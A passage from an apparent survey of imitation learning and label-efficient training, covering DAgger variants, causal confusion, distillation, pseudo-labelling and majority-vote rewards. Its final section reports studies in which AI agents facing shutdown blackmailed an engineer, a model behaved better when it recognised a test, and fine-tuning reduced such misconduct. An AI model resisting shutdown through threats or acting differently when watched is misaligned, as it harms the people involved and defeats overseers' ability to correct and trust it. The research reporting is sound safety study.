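The learner had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time, and Kelly and colleagues suspected that the apparent lag was spoiling the labels. They also tested a real car among simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's did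 neither. They warned that this was too little driving to support firm conclusions.

The researchers also used the takeovers to find where the learner was weak. The learner consisted of several networks. Each time the expert took over, the researchers recorded how much the networks disagreed, and they used these records to set a disagreement threshold. In simulation, runs that began in situations above the threshold had about 12 times the collision rate of runs that began below it.

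HG-DAgger depends on an expert who notices danger in time. It is reasonable to expect this of a driver on a test road, but a manager supervising the office assistant may not notice a deletion until the records are gone.

Takeovers also take up a lot of the expert's time, so it helps to get more training data from each one. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, do this by inventing situations near a recorded takeover and labelling each with a smooth movement back to the expert's path. It is hard to choose how far from the path to place these situations. If they are too close, they don't cover the learner's real mistakes, and if they are too far, the learner trains on situations it rarely reaches.

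Wang and Kantor's method estimates this distance from the policy itself. It uses a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. If a program adds a little noise to the expert's recorded action and the policy removes it, the resulting action stays close to what the expert did. With more noise, it moves towards what the policy would have done alone. Wang and Kantor simulate runs at 13 noise levels, measure how far the robot settles from the expert's path at each level, and extrapolate to the policy acting alone.

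When a simulated flat arm with three links had to reach through clutter, cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time. Five rounds of HG-DAgger raised this to 87.3%, and adding the calibrated situations raised it to 89.3%. The best fixed distance did equally well, but an engineer could find it only by trying several. The best distance shrank as the policy improved, and the largest distances hurt performance in later rounds.

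In a photorealistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, HG-DAgger succeeded 57.4% of the time after its first round, no better than cloning at 58.0%, while the calibrated method reached 68.8%. Most failures were collisions in the first second, so the expert's takeovers covered few of them. The calibrated method's lead shrank to about five points in the second round. These figures are imprecise because they come from only three repetitions. The expert in both tasks was a planning program, which doesn't get tired or react late as a person might.

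### Why robots carry out several actions before looking again

Robots often do better when they carry out actions in chunks. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues explained this by compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested a different explanation. Human demonstrators act partly on memory, such as how long they have already paused, whereas many robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames.

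To separate the explanations, they wrote two programs that demonstrated how to attach a leg to a table in simulation. One program acted only on the current and previous situations. The other also had human-like habits, such as pausing for a hidden number of steps or lining up the leg several times before inserting it. Policies trained on the first program did best when they took a new observation after every action. Policies trained on the second, like those trained on human demonstrations, did best with chunks of moderate length. With short chunks, the robot often hovered and repeatedly lined up the leg, because two frames don't show how many times it has already done so.

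Zeng and colleagues then used HG-DAgger to reduce compounding error directly. If that error were the main reason long chunks worked better, HG-DAgger's corrections should have made short chunks the better choice. After three rounds of 40 corrections each, the best chunk length had shifted slightly for policies trained on the program without memory, and not noticeably for the others. Compounding error did matter when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policies trained on the program without memory did best with chunks of four actions.

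Giving the policy more frames made long chunks unnecessary. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with human-like habits, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2% of runs. The best policy with two frames carried out six actions at a time and succeeded in 90.6%. In two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a small bag, the best chunk length fell from eight actions to two when the policy saw eight frames instead of two.

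The theorem of Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues concerns how fast errors can grow in the worst case, so these results don't contradict it. They do weaken the case for compounding error as the usual explanation for what robots do in practice, although the HG-DAgger comparison covers only one task. They also show a limit of expert correction, since corrections from an expert with the same hidden habits couldn't teach the robot when to stop lining up the leg.

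### Causal confusion

More frames helped in those tests, but extra information has often made cloned policies worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second sees only the road. The first network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light stays off until somebody brakes. The second network has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

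De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several standard control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, they printed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. The policies with this cue predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored fewer points when they played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which compared policies with and without the car's recent path as an input.

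| Input | Prediction error on held-out recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

An engineer who chose between these policies by their prediction error would pick the worse driver.

Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, and then find out which subset to use. The program tries some of the 2ⁿ possible subsets of n inputs, either by letting the policy act and adding up the reward or by asking an expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions. In two control tasks, the reward method identified the true causes within tens of runs, and the expert method needed far fewer questions than DAgger. In the Atari games, however, only the reward method worked. The researchers attribute this to agreement with an expert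 being an imperfect guide to how well a policy plays. Both methods also need inputs that separate the cause from the misleading cue, which a raw camera image doesn't provide.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argued that the problem comes from feedback rather than causation. In the experiments above, the learner could see everything that influenced the expert, so plain cloning would learn the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation. But a policy that relies on its previous action may brake once by mistake, see that it has just braked, and go on braking. On this account, causal confusion is a form of drift in which the errors are concentrated on a cue that the agent's own actions change.

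The disagreement affects which remedy an engineer needs. Spencer and colleagues argue that more data is enough if the policy can copy the expert exactly, and they found that plain cloning did very well on the usual benchmarks for this reason. If the policy can't copy the expert exactly, but the expert occasionally visits every situation the learner will reach, they say old recordings and a good simulator can be enough. The learner needs an expert to answer new questions only when the expert never visits some of those situations. They agree that a cause hidden from the learner would be a true causal problem that unlimited data could not solve.

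Later researchers mostly dealt with particular forms of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that repeat their previous action and offers a remedy that needs only recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked during demonstrations to direct the network's attention. According to *BPP* (2026), most successful robot policies still act only on the current observation because adding history often worsens their performance. Its method gives the policy a few meaningful past frames instead of all of them.

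*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes causal confusion as a continuing hazard, since nobody has shown that a fix for one form carries over to another. Guo and colleagues found it in a common way of correcting a large robot model, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a small network to add corrections to its actions. Suppose the large model would move the gripper 5 millimetres and the operator moves it 8. The label for the small network is then +3. If the small network can see the 5, it can subtract it, and it then has to learn the operator's whole movement of 8. Guo and colleagues prove that training the small network this way is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, which a small network can't do well from a handful of takeovers. They therefore hide the large model's action from the small network.

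### Robots in changed surroundings

A cue that becomes unreliable when the agent makes mistakes can also become unreliable when its surroundings change. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), a robot had learned from demonstrations to handle a cube. Its performance dropped drastically after a mild change to the surroundings, although the cube still determined the right action. The failure came from the changed setting rather than from drift, so correcting the robot's mistakes in the original room might not have prevented it.

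Training in many places reduces this dependence. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed its robot model π0.5 cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. But broad training doesn't guarantee precision. When Guo and colleagues had π0.5 insert a plug into a real socket, it succeeded 10.0% of the time. They then trained a correction network on site while an operator kept taking over when needed. After two hours of human data, the success rate rose to 53.3%, higher than with HG-DAgger or a reinforcement learning method that also uses human takeovers.

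Their simulated tests included tasks from LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as camera position, lighting and the arrangement of objects, and from BEHAVIOR-1K, which consists of household activities. On selected tasks, corrections raised success rates by 19 to 36 percentage points. The general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra reached 99.6% on LIBERO-Plus when only its prompt was changed, so at least one system can handle changed lighting or a moved camera well in simulation. The socket result shows that contact with real objects can still be difficult, and that labels collected in the new place help a lot.

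### DAgger for software agents

A language model can also supply the labels, which makes DAgger practical for software agents. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained student models with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), using a 30-billion-parameter model specialised in programming as the teacher. The agents had to solve real problems in software projects by searching files, editing code and running commands over many turns.

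As in the original algorithm, student and teacher alternate at random and the teacher labels every turn. The teacher acts often at first, so that the student's early mistakes don't ruin the runs, and less often later in training. Switching control doesn't cause the trouble here that it did for human drivers, because a language model isn't affected by lag in the controls.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects. To solve one, the agent has to make changes that pass the project's tests.

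| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation, the best established alternative, by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair because that method used 293 training tasks, while the others had 2,338 available. All these figures compare ways of training small models and don't measure what the best software agents of 2026 can do.

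Li and colleagues also measured drift more directly by letting the 4B student act alone and calculating how far its word probabilities were from the teacher's in the situations it reached. With supervised fine-tuning, this gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as the student continued training on the teacher's runs. With DAgger, the gap stayed near 0.10.

### When the teacher reads the learner's reasoning

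On-policy distillation also trains a student in situations it reaches itself, but the teacher grades the student's words instead of writing its own answer. For each word or part of a word a that the student writes in context s, the training signal is

ln π_T(a | s) − ln π_θ(a | s),

where π_T is the teacher's probability and π_θ the student's. Suppose the office assistant begins a reply with "Deleted", to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.05. The signal is ln 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. The engineer needs the teacher's probabilities, which some commercial models don't reveal.

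On-policy distillation gives a student feedback on every word, so it learns quickly. *ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The student reached 30.5% with reinforcement learning and 76.6%, the same as its teacher, with on-policy distillation. Imitation tends to level off near the teacher's score. The student reached 82.8% with a schedule that gradually shifted weight from the teacher's signal to the reward.

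Tan and colleagues noticed that the teacher and student seemed to disagree less late in a run, even though the student's predictions remained uncertain. They suggested that the two models' predictions became more alike because both were based on a history full of the student's errors. A small disagreement could then hide gaps in what the student had learned.

*State-OPD* (2026) reports a test of how the student's reasoning affects the teacher. The researchers stopped a student partway through household tasks and had a much larger teacher finish them. The teacher read either everything the student had written, including its reasoning, or only the task and the student's actions and observations. For a 4B student, removing the reasoning raised the teacher's success rate by 0.8 percentage points when the teacher took over early and by 20.3 points when it took over late. Without the reasoning,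 disagreement between teacher and student grew over the run instead of shrinking. The teacher had been agreeing with the student partly because it was reading the student's mistaken account of events.

The researchers then trained students with labels from a teacher that couldn't see the students' earlier reasoning, and sampled extra answers when the student was unsure. For the 4B student, average success across three sets of tasks rose to 31.7%, compared with 26.1% for the best alternative. For a 1.7B student, the gain was only 0.3 points. Each result comes from a single training run, and the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

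DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert's label is right in any situation the learner reaches. These results show how this assumption can fail even when the expert is much more capable than the learner. If the office assistant wrongly notes that a client has agreed to a deletion, a manager who reads the note may approve the next step. Showing the manager the messages and the assistant's actions, without its commentary, would remove this source of error. The manager may still need the commentary, for example to find out why the assistant acted as it did.

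### Judging an action before or after the rest of the run

A teacher can also lack information that appears later. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used models that answer with a choice or a score instead of text, both to choose actions and to judge actions in recorded runs. One model, JEV, completed 70.8% of the household tasks that required placing two objects in either order, but only 14.7% of those in which one step had to come first. When asked to put a heated mug on a table, it tended to put the cold mug there without heating it first.

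JEV made the same mistake when it judged actions after seeing only the run so far. In one recorded run, the agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out again and heated it. JEV scored the premature placement 0.79 out of 1 for helpfulness and opening the microwave 0.20. After seeing the whole run, it scored them 0.60 and 0.76.

Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores, together with rewards for completed tasks, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter agent. They varied JEV's input and what they asked it. The table gives the agent's success rate on the household tasks and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

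| What JEV saw | Question about each action | Household tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV not used | None | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Run so far | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Run so far | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole run | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The scores JEV gave without seeing what came next were clearly useful, so these results aren't evidence against labelling actions as they are taken. But such labels are limited by the judge's foresight, and a judge may overlook the same preparatory step as the agent. Christiano conceded a similar limit for approval-directed agents.

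Aiyer and colleagues found that knowing the outcome biases people's judgement of a decision, which seems to conflict with the previous result. The two results are compatible if later steps can reveal two kinds of fact. Seeing the agent heat the mug reveals why it opened the microwave, which a careful judge could have worked out beforehand. But a later step might also reveal that a thief had taken over a client's account, which the assistant could not have known. In a simulated kitchen with fixed rules, later steps mostly reveal facts a careful judge could have worked out. In an office they reveal both kinds, so a judge who sees the whole run may give the assistant credit for luck.

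The question put to JEV also made a large difference. When JEV was given the whole run and asked whether the task would succeed, it gave every action nearly the same score, because all the actions shared one outcome. On the household tasks, adding those scores to the rewards worked worse than using the rewards alone. A teacher who reviews the office assistant's work at the end of the day should therefore ask what each reply contributed, not whether the client will stay.

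### Whether fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning when the rules of a task change. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the model was told this in its instructions. Fine-tuning made the model worse at the changed game than it had been before training, while reinforcement learning made it better. The same happened in a navigation task with changed directions. The model still needed some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, because otherwise it didn't produce answers in a usable form.

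A reply by Lin and colleagues (2025), *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attributed much of this failure to the training examples. If every example has the same instructions, a model can fit all the labels without using the instructions. When the researchers varied the instructions during fine-tuning, the model handled new versions of them much better. Examples with worked reasoning also helped it with harder problems. The failure resembles causal confusion and illustrates Yudkowsky's point that many rules fit the same labels.

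The software experiments also count against a simple contrast between the two methods. Li and colleagues did not train on SWE-bench Verified, yet fine-tuning on the teacher's runs doubled the 4B student's success there, while reinforcement learning on a smaller set of tasks hardly changed it. In *State-OPD*, the 4B student succeeded in 45.7% of unfamiliar household tasks and 43.4% of familiar ones. In both experiments, though, what counted as a good action stayed much the same between training and testing, whereas the card game changed a rule that had been constant throughout training.

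The reply's results suggest training the office assistant on deletion requests under several record-keeping rules, and stating the rule each time, so that the assistant can't match the labels without using the rule.

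## Experiments in stretching a few labels over many decisions

A software agent can produce thousands of runs overnight, but a person has to read each run before labelling it. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that comparing two answers takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes and costs $10 to $30. At that price, the firm with the office assistant would pay $3,000 to $9,000 to label 300 emails, and $3 million to $9 million to label 300,000.

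In 2016 Christiano described semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees a reward in only a few of its runs but its performance counts in all of them. In one variant, the agent also chooses which runs a person should label. He suggested training the agent on a second model's predictions of the person's ratings. As in DAgger, the person has to keep adding labels as the agent's behaviour changes.

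*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach. People compared pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and a reward model learned from their choices. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movement with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions.

### Label spreading

Label spreading passes labels from one decision to similar ones:

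1. Link each pair of decisions that a similarity measure rates as close.
2. Fix the labelled decisions at their labels.
3. Give the other decisions the values that make Σ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² as small as possible.

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are the values of two linked decisions, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of their link. At the minimum, the value of each unlabelled decision is the average of its neighbours' values, weighted by link strength.

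Suppose the assistant has five deletion requests linked in a chain, and every link is equally strong. An expert labels the two end requests, giving 1 to the one that is safe to carry out and 0 to the one that isn't.

| Request | Value |
|---|---|
| Delete a duplicate newsletter | 1 (label) |
| Delete last year's newsletters | 0.75 |
| Delete old letters from suppliers | 0.5 |
| Delete old letters from clients | 0.25 |
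| Delete a client's unpaid invoices | 0 (label) |

The value changes by 0.25 across each of the four links, so the sum of squares is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. A drop from 1 to 0 across a single link would give a sum of 1. The 0.5 for the supplier letters means only that they are equally far from both labels. It doesn't measure disagreement among managers, and all five might say the letters are safe to delete.

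Label spreading and the other methods in this section all assume, in some form, that similar situations deserve similar decisions. Goodman's objection applies to all of them, because someone or something has to determine what counts as similar. The assumption fails when one small detail reverses the right decision. Suppose a sixth request also concerns a duplicate newsletter, but the thread includes a line from the firm's lawyers telling staff to delete nothing. If its only link is to the first request, the method gives it a value of 1. Thousands more unlabelled newsletters wouldn't correct this. The engineer needs a label on a request of this kind, or a similarity measure that gives great weight to the lawyers' instruction.

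### Scoring stored robot runs

A reward model can stretch labels without explicit links between cases, because a neural network tends to give similar scores to inputs it represents similarly. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) used a reward model to score recorded runs of a simulated robot arm on four tasks, including putting an object in a box and stacking a banana. Each task had about 8,000 runs, half of which were available for training the reward model.

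In one version, the labels showed only that a run had succeeded, without showing when. Depending on the task, 181 to 371 runs had such a label. The method worked as follows:

1. In each labelled run, mark every moment up to a chosen time as 0 and every later moment as 1.
2. Mark every moment in the unlabelled runs as 0, even though some of those runs succeeded.
3. Split the runs into two halves and train a reward model on each.
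4. Have each model score the half it wasn't trained on, then train new models on those scores. Repeat this several times.
5. Score the stored runs with the resulting reward model and train a policy on them.

The rough marks in the second step mislabel some successes as failures. The later rounds can correct this, because a model that has learned what success looks like can give a high score to a successful moment in an unlabelled run. Splitting the data prevents a model from repeating the marks it was trained on.

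Behaviour cloning from the labelled runs scored between a third and two thirds as high as a policy trained with the true rewards. The semi-supervised method came much closer to that policy's score and nearly matched it on several tasks.

In another version, the labels marked success or failure at every moment, but in only 16 to 47 runs per task. A reward model trained on these runs alone sometimes led to a policy no better than cloning. Adding the unlabelled runs, with every moment marked 0, brought the policy close to the one trained with true rewards. The model without unlabelled runs seldom did as well, even with eight times as many labels. Konyushkova and colleagues concluded that moment-by-moment labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 successful runs but help when there are only 20 to 50.

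The result also depended on how the policy used the learned rewards. The main experiments used a method that copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those with better predicted results. An alternative, D4PG, performed reasonably well on two tasks with the true rewards but failed completely with the learned ones. The researchers think the copying method tolerates errors because it stays close to recorded behaviour. All the labels came from the simulator's success signal, so the experiment didn't test the effect of mistakes by human labellers.

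Using cautious reward estimates can also limit the damage from bad guesses. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each unlabelled step a lower bound on its likely reward instead of the best estimate. If the reward model estimates 0.8 ± 0.1 for one reply and 0.9 ± 0.4 for another, the cautious scores are 0.7 and 0.5, so the agent learns to prefer the first. In a simulation where the labelled runs came from a nearly optimal policy and the unlabelled ones from random exploration, training on the cautious scores clearly outperformed training on ordinary estimates.

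### Actions recovered from video

Videos of people working are plentiful, but most don't record which keys the person pressed. OpenAI's 2022 project Video PreTraining addressed this in the video game Minecraft. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. A model learned to infer each action from the frames before and after it, which is easier than choosing an action without seeing what follows. OpenAI used this model to label about 70,000 hours of internet video, then trained a policy on the labelled video by behaviour cloning. After further training by reinforcement learning, the agent made a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long series of steps, in 2.5% of ten-minute runs.

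In 2025, VideoAgentTrek applied the same idea to office software. Its model inferred clicks and typing from 39,000 tutorial videos, producing 1.52 million labelled steps. Training an agent on these steps before training it on ordinary demonstrations raised its success on OSWorld-Verified, a set of computer tasks, from 9.3% to 15.8%. The comparison shows that inferred actions can add to what an agent learns from ordinary demonstrations, though the best agents of 2026 do far better.

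These models infer what somebody did, not whether it was right. If a video shows a clerk carelessly deleting records, the model can label the click correctly, and an assistant trained on that label can still learn a bad decision.

### Unlabelled answers and human preferences

Pseudo-labelling means training a model on the labelled examples, using its confident guesses to label more examples, and then training on both. Lee and colleagues applied this to people's preferences between answers. Their method scores the answers in the labelled pairs and finds the threshold that best separates preferred answers from rejected ones. It labels unlabelled answers above the threshold as good and those below it as bad. Training begins with the labelled pairs and gradually shifts towards the pseudo-labels.

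A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unlabelled answers won 26.7% of its comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, as judged by another language model and corrected for answer length. The best rival method reached 18.2% with the same pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. This training gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model no advantage at 611 pairs (14.8% against 14.9%), but a clear one at 6,113 pairs (20.7% against 16.7%). In an example about sewing on a button, the trained model copied the step-by-step format of a similar unlabelled answer, so some of the gain may have come from copying good answers rather than from predicting people's preferences better.

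Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *PerSPL* that pseudo-labels can also make a preference model worse. They trained reward models for individual users, each of whom had labelled only a few pairs. A comparison fixes only the difference between two scores, so a model could score the answers to one question 101 and 100 and the answers to another 1 and 0. It would rank both pairs correctly, but a single threshold of 50 would class the rejected answer to the first question as good and the preferred answer to the second as bad. To prevent this, they trained the models to keep each pair's average score near zero, which would turn both pairs in this example into 0.5 and −0.5.

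On two datasets, adding unlabelled answers without this centring lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points for users whose labels were used in the main training. With centring, the same kind of data raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Centring made almost no difference without unlabelled data.

Xu and colleagues also varied the source of the unlabelled answers. These answers added 3.2 points when they came from the same language models as the labelled ones, but only 0.7 points when they all came from other models, a mild change of setting.

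Even a perfect model of each manager's preferences would leave the overcharging case unsettled.

### Training on a majority vote

A language model can label a maths problem by answering it many times and treating the most common answer as correct. Training then rewards the attempts that gave that answer. If six of eight attempts give 12 and two give 15, training makes 12 more likely, even if the right answer is 15.

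More attempts help only when the model is usually right. The table shows the chance that the majority answer is right on a question with two possible answers.

| Chance that one attempt is right | 3 attempts | 33 attempts | 101 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 88% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 12% | 2% |

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for questions with two answers, extra votes remove the error due to chance but not the error due to a model's tendency to give the wrong answer. Without outside labels, an engineer generally can't tell whether a confident majority is right.

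Training can then strengthen the mistake, because rewarding the wrong answer makes it more common and gives it a larger majority in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and reports that wrong majorities are much more common on harder problems. A partial remedy is to take the votes from a fixed earlier version of the model, so that new mistakes can't change the labels. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), this kept training stable and led to about the same performance.

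*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why majority votes often work as training labels even when many are wrong. Each training step combines hundreds of problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, while those of the right labels add up. If each label is wrong independently with probability ε, the average step keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its full size, or 40% when 30% of the labels are wrong.

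Wilson and colleagues confirmed this by reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards at random, which left the direction intact, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length destroyed it. On five models, the direction from majority votes matched the direction from correct labels as closely as they could measure. Training with correct labels still gave better results, and the researchers expect majority votes to fail when errors share a cause or accumulate as training repeats the same problems.

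For the office assistant, unrelated wrong guesses about a thousand client questions might do little harm. But a belief that every deletion request from an internal address is routine would produce the same error each time, and a larger batch of emails wouldn't cancel that error out.

### Choosing which guesses to trust and what to label

A few correct labels can help an engineer decide which of a model's guesses to keep. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first train a model on labelled problems alone and record how its success rate on them changes. For each unlabelled problem, they track how often the model's answers match its most common answer. They keep the problems where this rate changes in a similar way to the success rate on labelled problems, assuming that problems learned in a similar way have more reliable majority answers.

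| Training data | Average score on maths tests |
|---|---|
| 1,000 labelled problems | 39.4% |
| The same, plus 3,000 unlabelled with majority votes | 39.2% |
| The same, plus 3,000 unlabelled with TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled problems | 43.1% |

With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, TraPO scored 45.6%, about the same as training on 45,000 labelled problems (45.5%). Unselected guesses did more harm when the unlabelled problems came from other subjects. A model trained on 1,000 labelled maths problems and 1,000 of these unlabelled problems scored only 35.2% in maths with majority votes, compared with 41.0% with TraPO. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that also beat full supervision with 10% of the labels.

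The engineer can also choose which problems to label as training proceeds. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced CARE, which sorts each batch of problems with two small classifiers. The first estimates whether the majority answer to a problem is right, and CARE keeps the most reliable answers. For each remaining problem, the second estimates how much a wrong majority answer would distort the training signal. CARE requests labels for the problems with the largest expected distortion and discards the rest.

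The researchers tested it on three sizes of the Qwen3 model. The table gives average scores on six sets of maths problems.

| Labels | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by the true distortion | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
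| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Randomly chosen labels made almost no difference when the other 80% of problems kept their majority votes. Models trained on the labelled problems and all the guesses did worse than models trained on the labelled problems alone. CARE even beat the method that knew the true distortion, which suggests that discarding doubtful guesses mattered, as well as choosing good questions. When Wang and colleagues removed only the wrong majority labels from training, the performance collapse disappeared, which is strong evidence that those labels caused it.

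CARE's classifiers estimate reliability from signs such as how much the answers agree, how long they are and the model's internal activity. A confident mistake could pass this check, especially if few labelled examples contain a similar mistake. A firm using such a method could therefore reserve part of its labelling budget for deletion requests that look routine, including some where all the answers agree.

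## Experiments on what language models learn from examples of good conduct

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published simulations in which an AI agent learned from a company's email that the company was about to shut it down. In one simulation, the emails also revealed that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude 4 and models from other developers sometimes threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so acting alone in a simulated office was unlike most of what it had been trained on for safety. Researchers have since used similar tests to find out which examples of good conduct improve a model's decisions in situations unlike those in the examples.

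### Declining temptations, with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several kinds of training example on Claude Sonnet 4. Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of test runs, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, in which an assistant could advance its goal by doing something unethical. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 runs in which the assistant declined. Although every example showed the right decision in a situation much like the tests, the misconduct rate fell only to 15%.

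The researchers then changed how they produced the examples. They gave the assistant an extra instruction to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, then deleted this instruction before training the model on the answers. In the new answers, the assistant still declined every time, but it more often discussed the ethics of the situation. Misconduct fell to about 3% after this training.

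Both sets gave reasons, but the reasons in the plain set were briefer. In a published answer from the plain set, an assistant that assesses damaged ships refuses to sabotage a rival system because this would compromise its integrity. In an answer from the other set, an assistant explains that changing performance data would falsify records, then plans to state its objection openly and go through the proper channels. This answer also includes a practical alternative to the misconduct, which may have helped independently of the fuller reasons.

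### Advice to people with dilemmas

A model trained on scenarios that resemble its tests may learn to behave well only in those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found that this training could reduce misconduct in the tests without reducing it in a broader automated audit. They therefore wrote different examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice.

In one of these conversations, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network should be open to automated defensive action without human approval. The model declines to choose a number and suggests automating small, reversible measures, keeping human approval for larger ones and looking for ways to speed up the approval process. In these conversations the model has no tools, and the user is the one facing temptation.

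The table gives the size of each training set in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Declining temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining, with fuller ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

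Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test, and the resulting model also did best overall in an older version of the automated audit. For the office assistant, the equivalent would be training on conversations in which a manager asks whether it is right to delete records during a dispute.

Claude wrote the advice in stages, using Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how its models should think and behave. It composed a dilemma, revised the user's message, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the revision of the user's message, misconduct was 2%, which is within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewrite, it was 19%, almost as high as with no added training. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the quality of the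 answers. But the rewrite could improve both the advice and the reasons for it, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Anthropic's released models give some further evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on temptations similar to those in the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. In situations far from its training examples, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which had the newer training. These models differ in many other ways, so this evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiments.

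Sonnet 4.5's good test result may also have depended partly on recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% after researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that a model falls back on what it learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs, in situations its safety training doesn't cover. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

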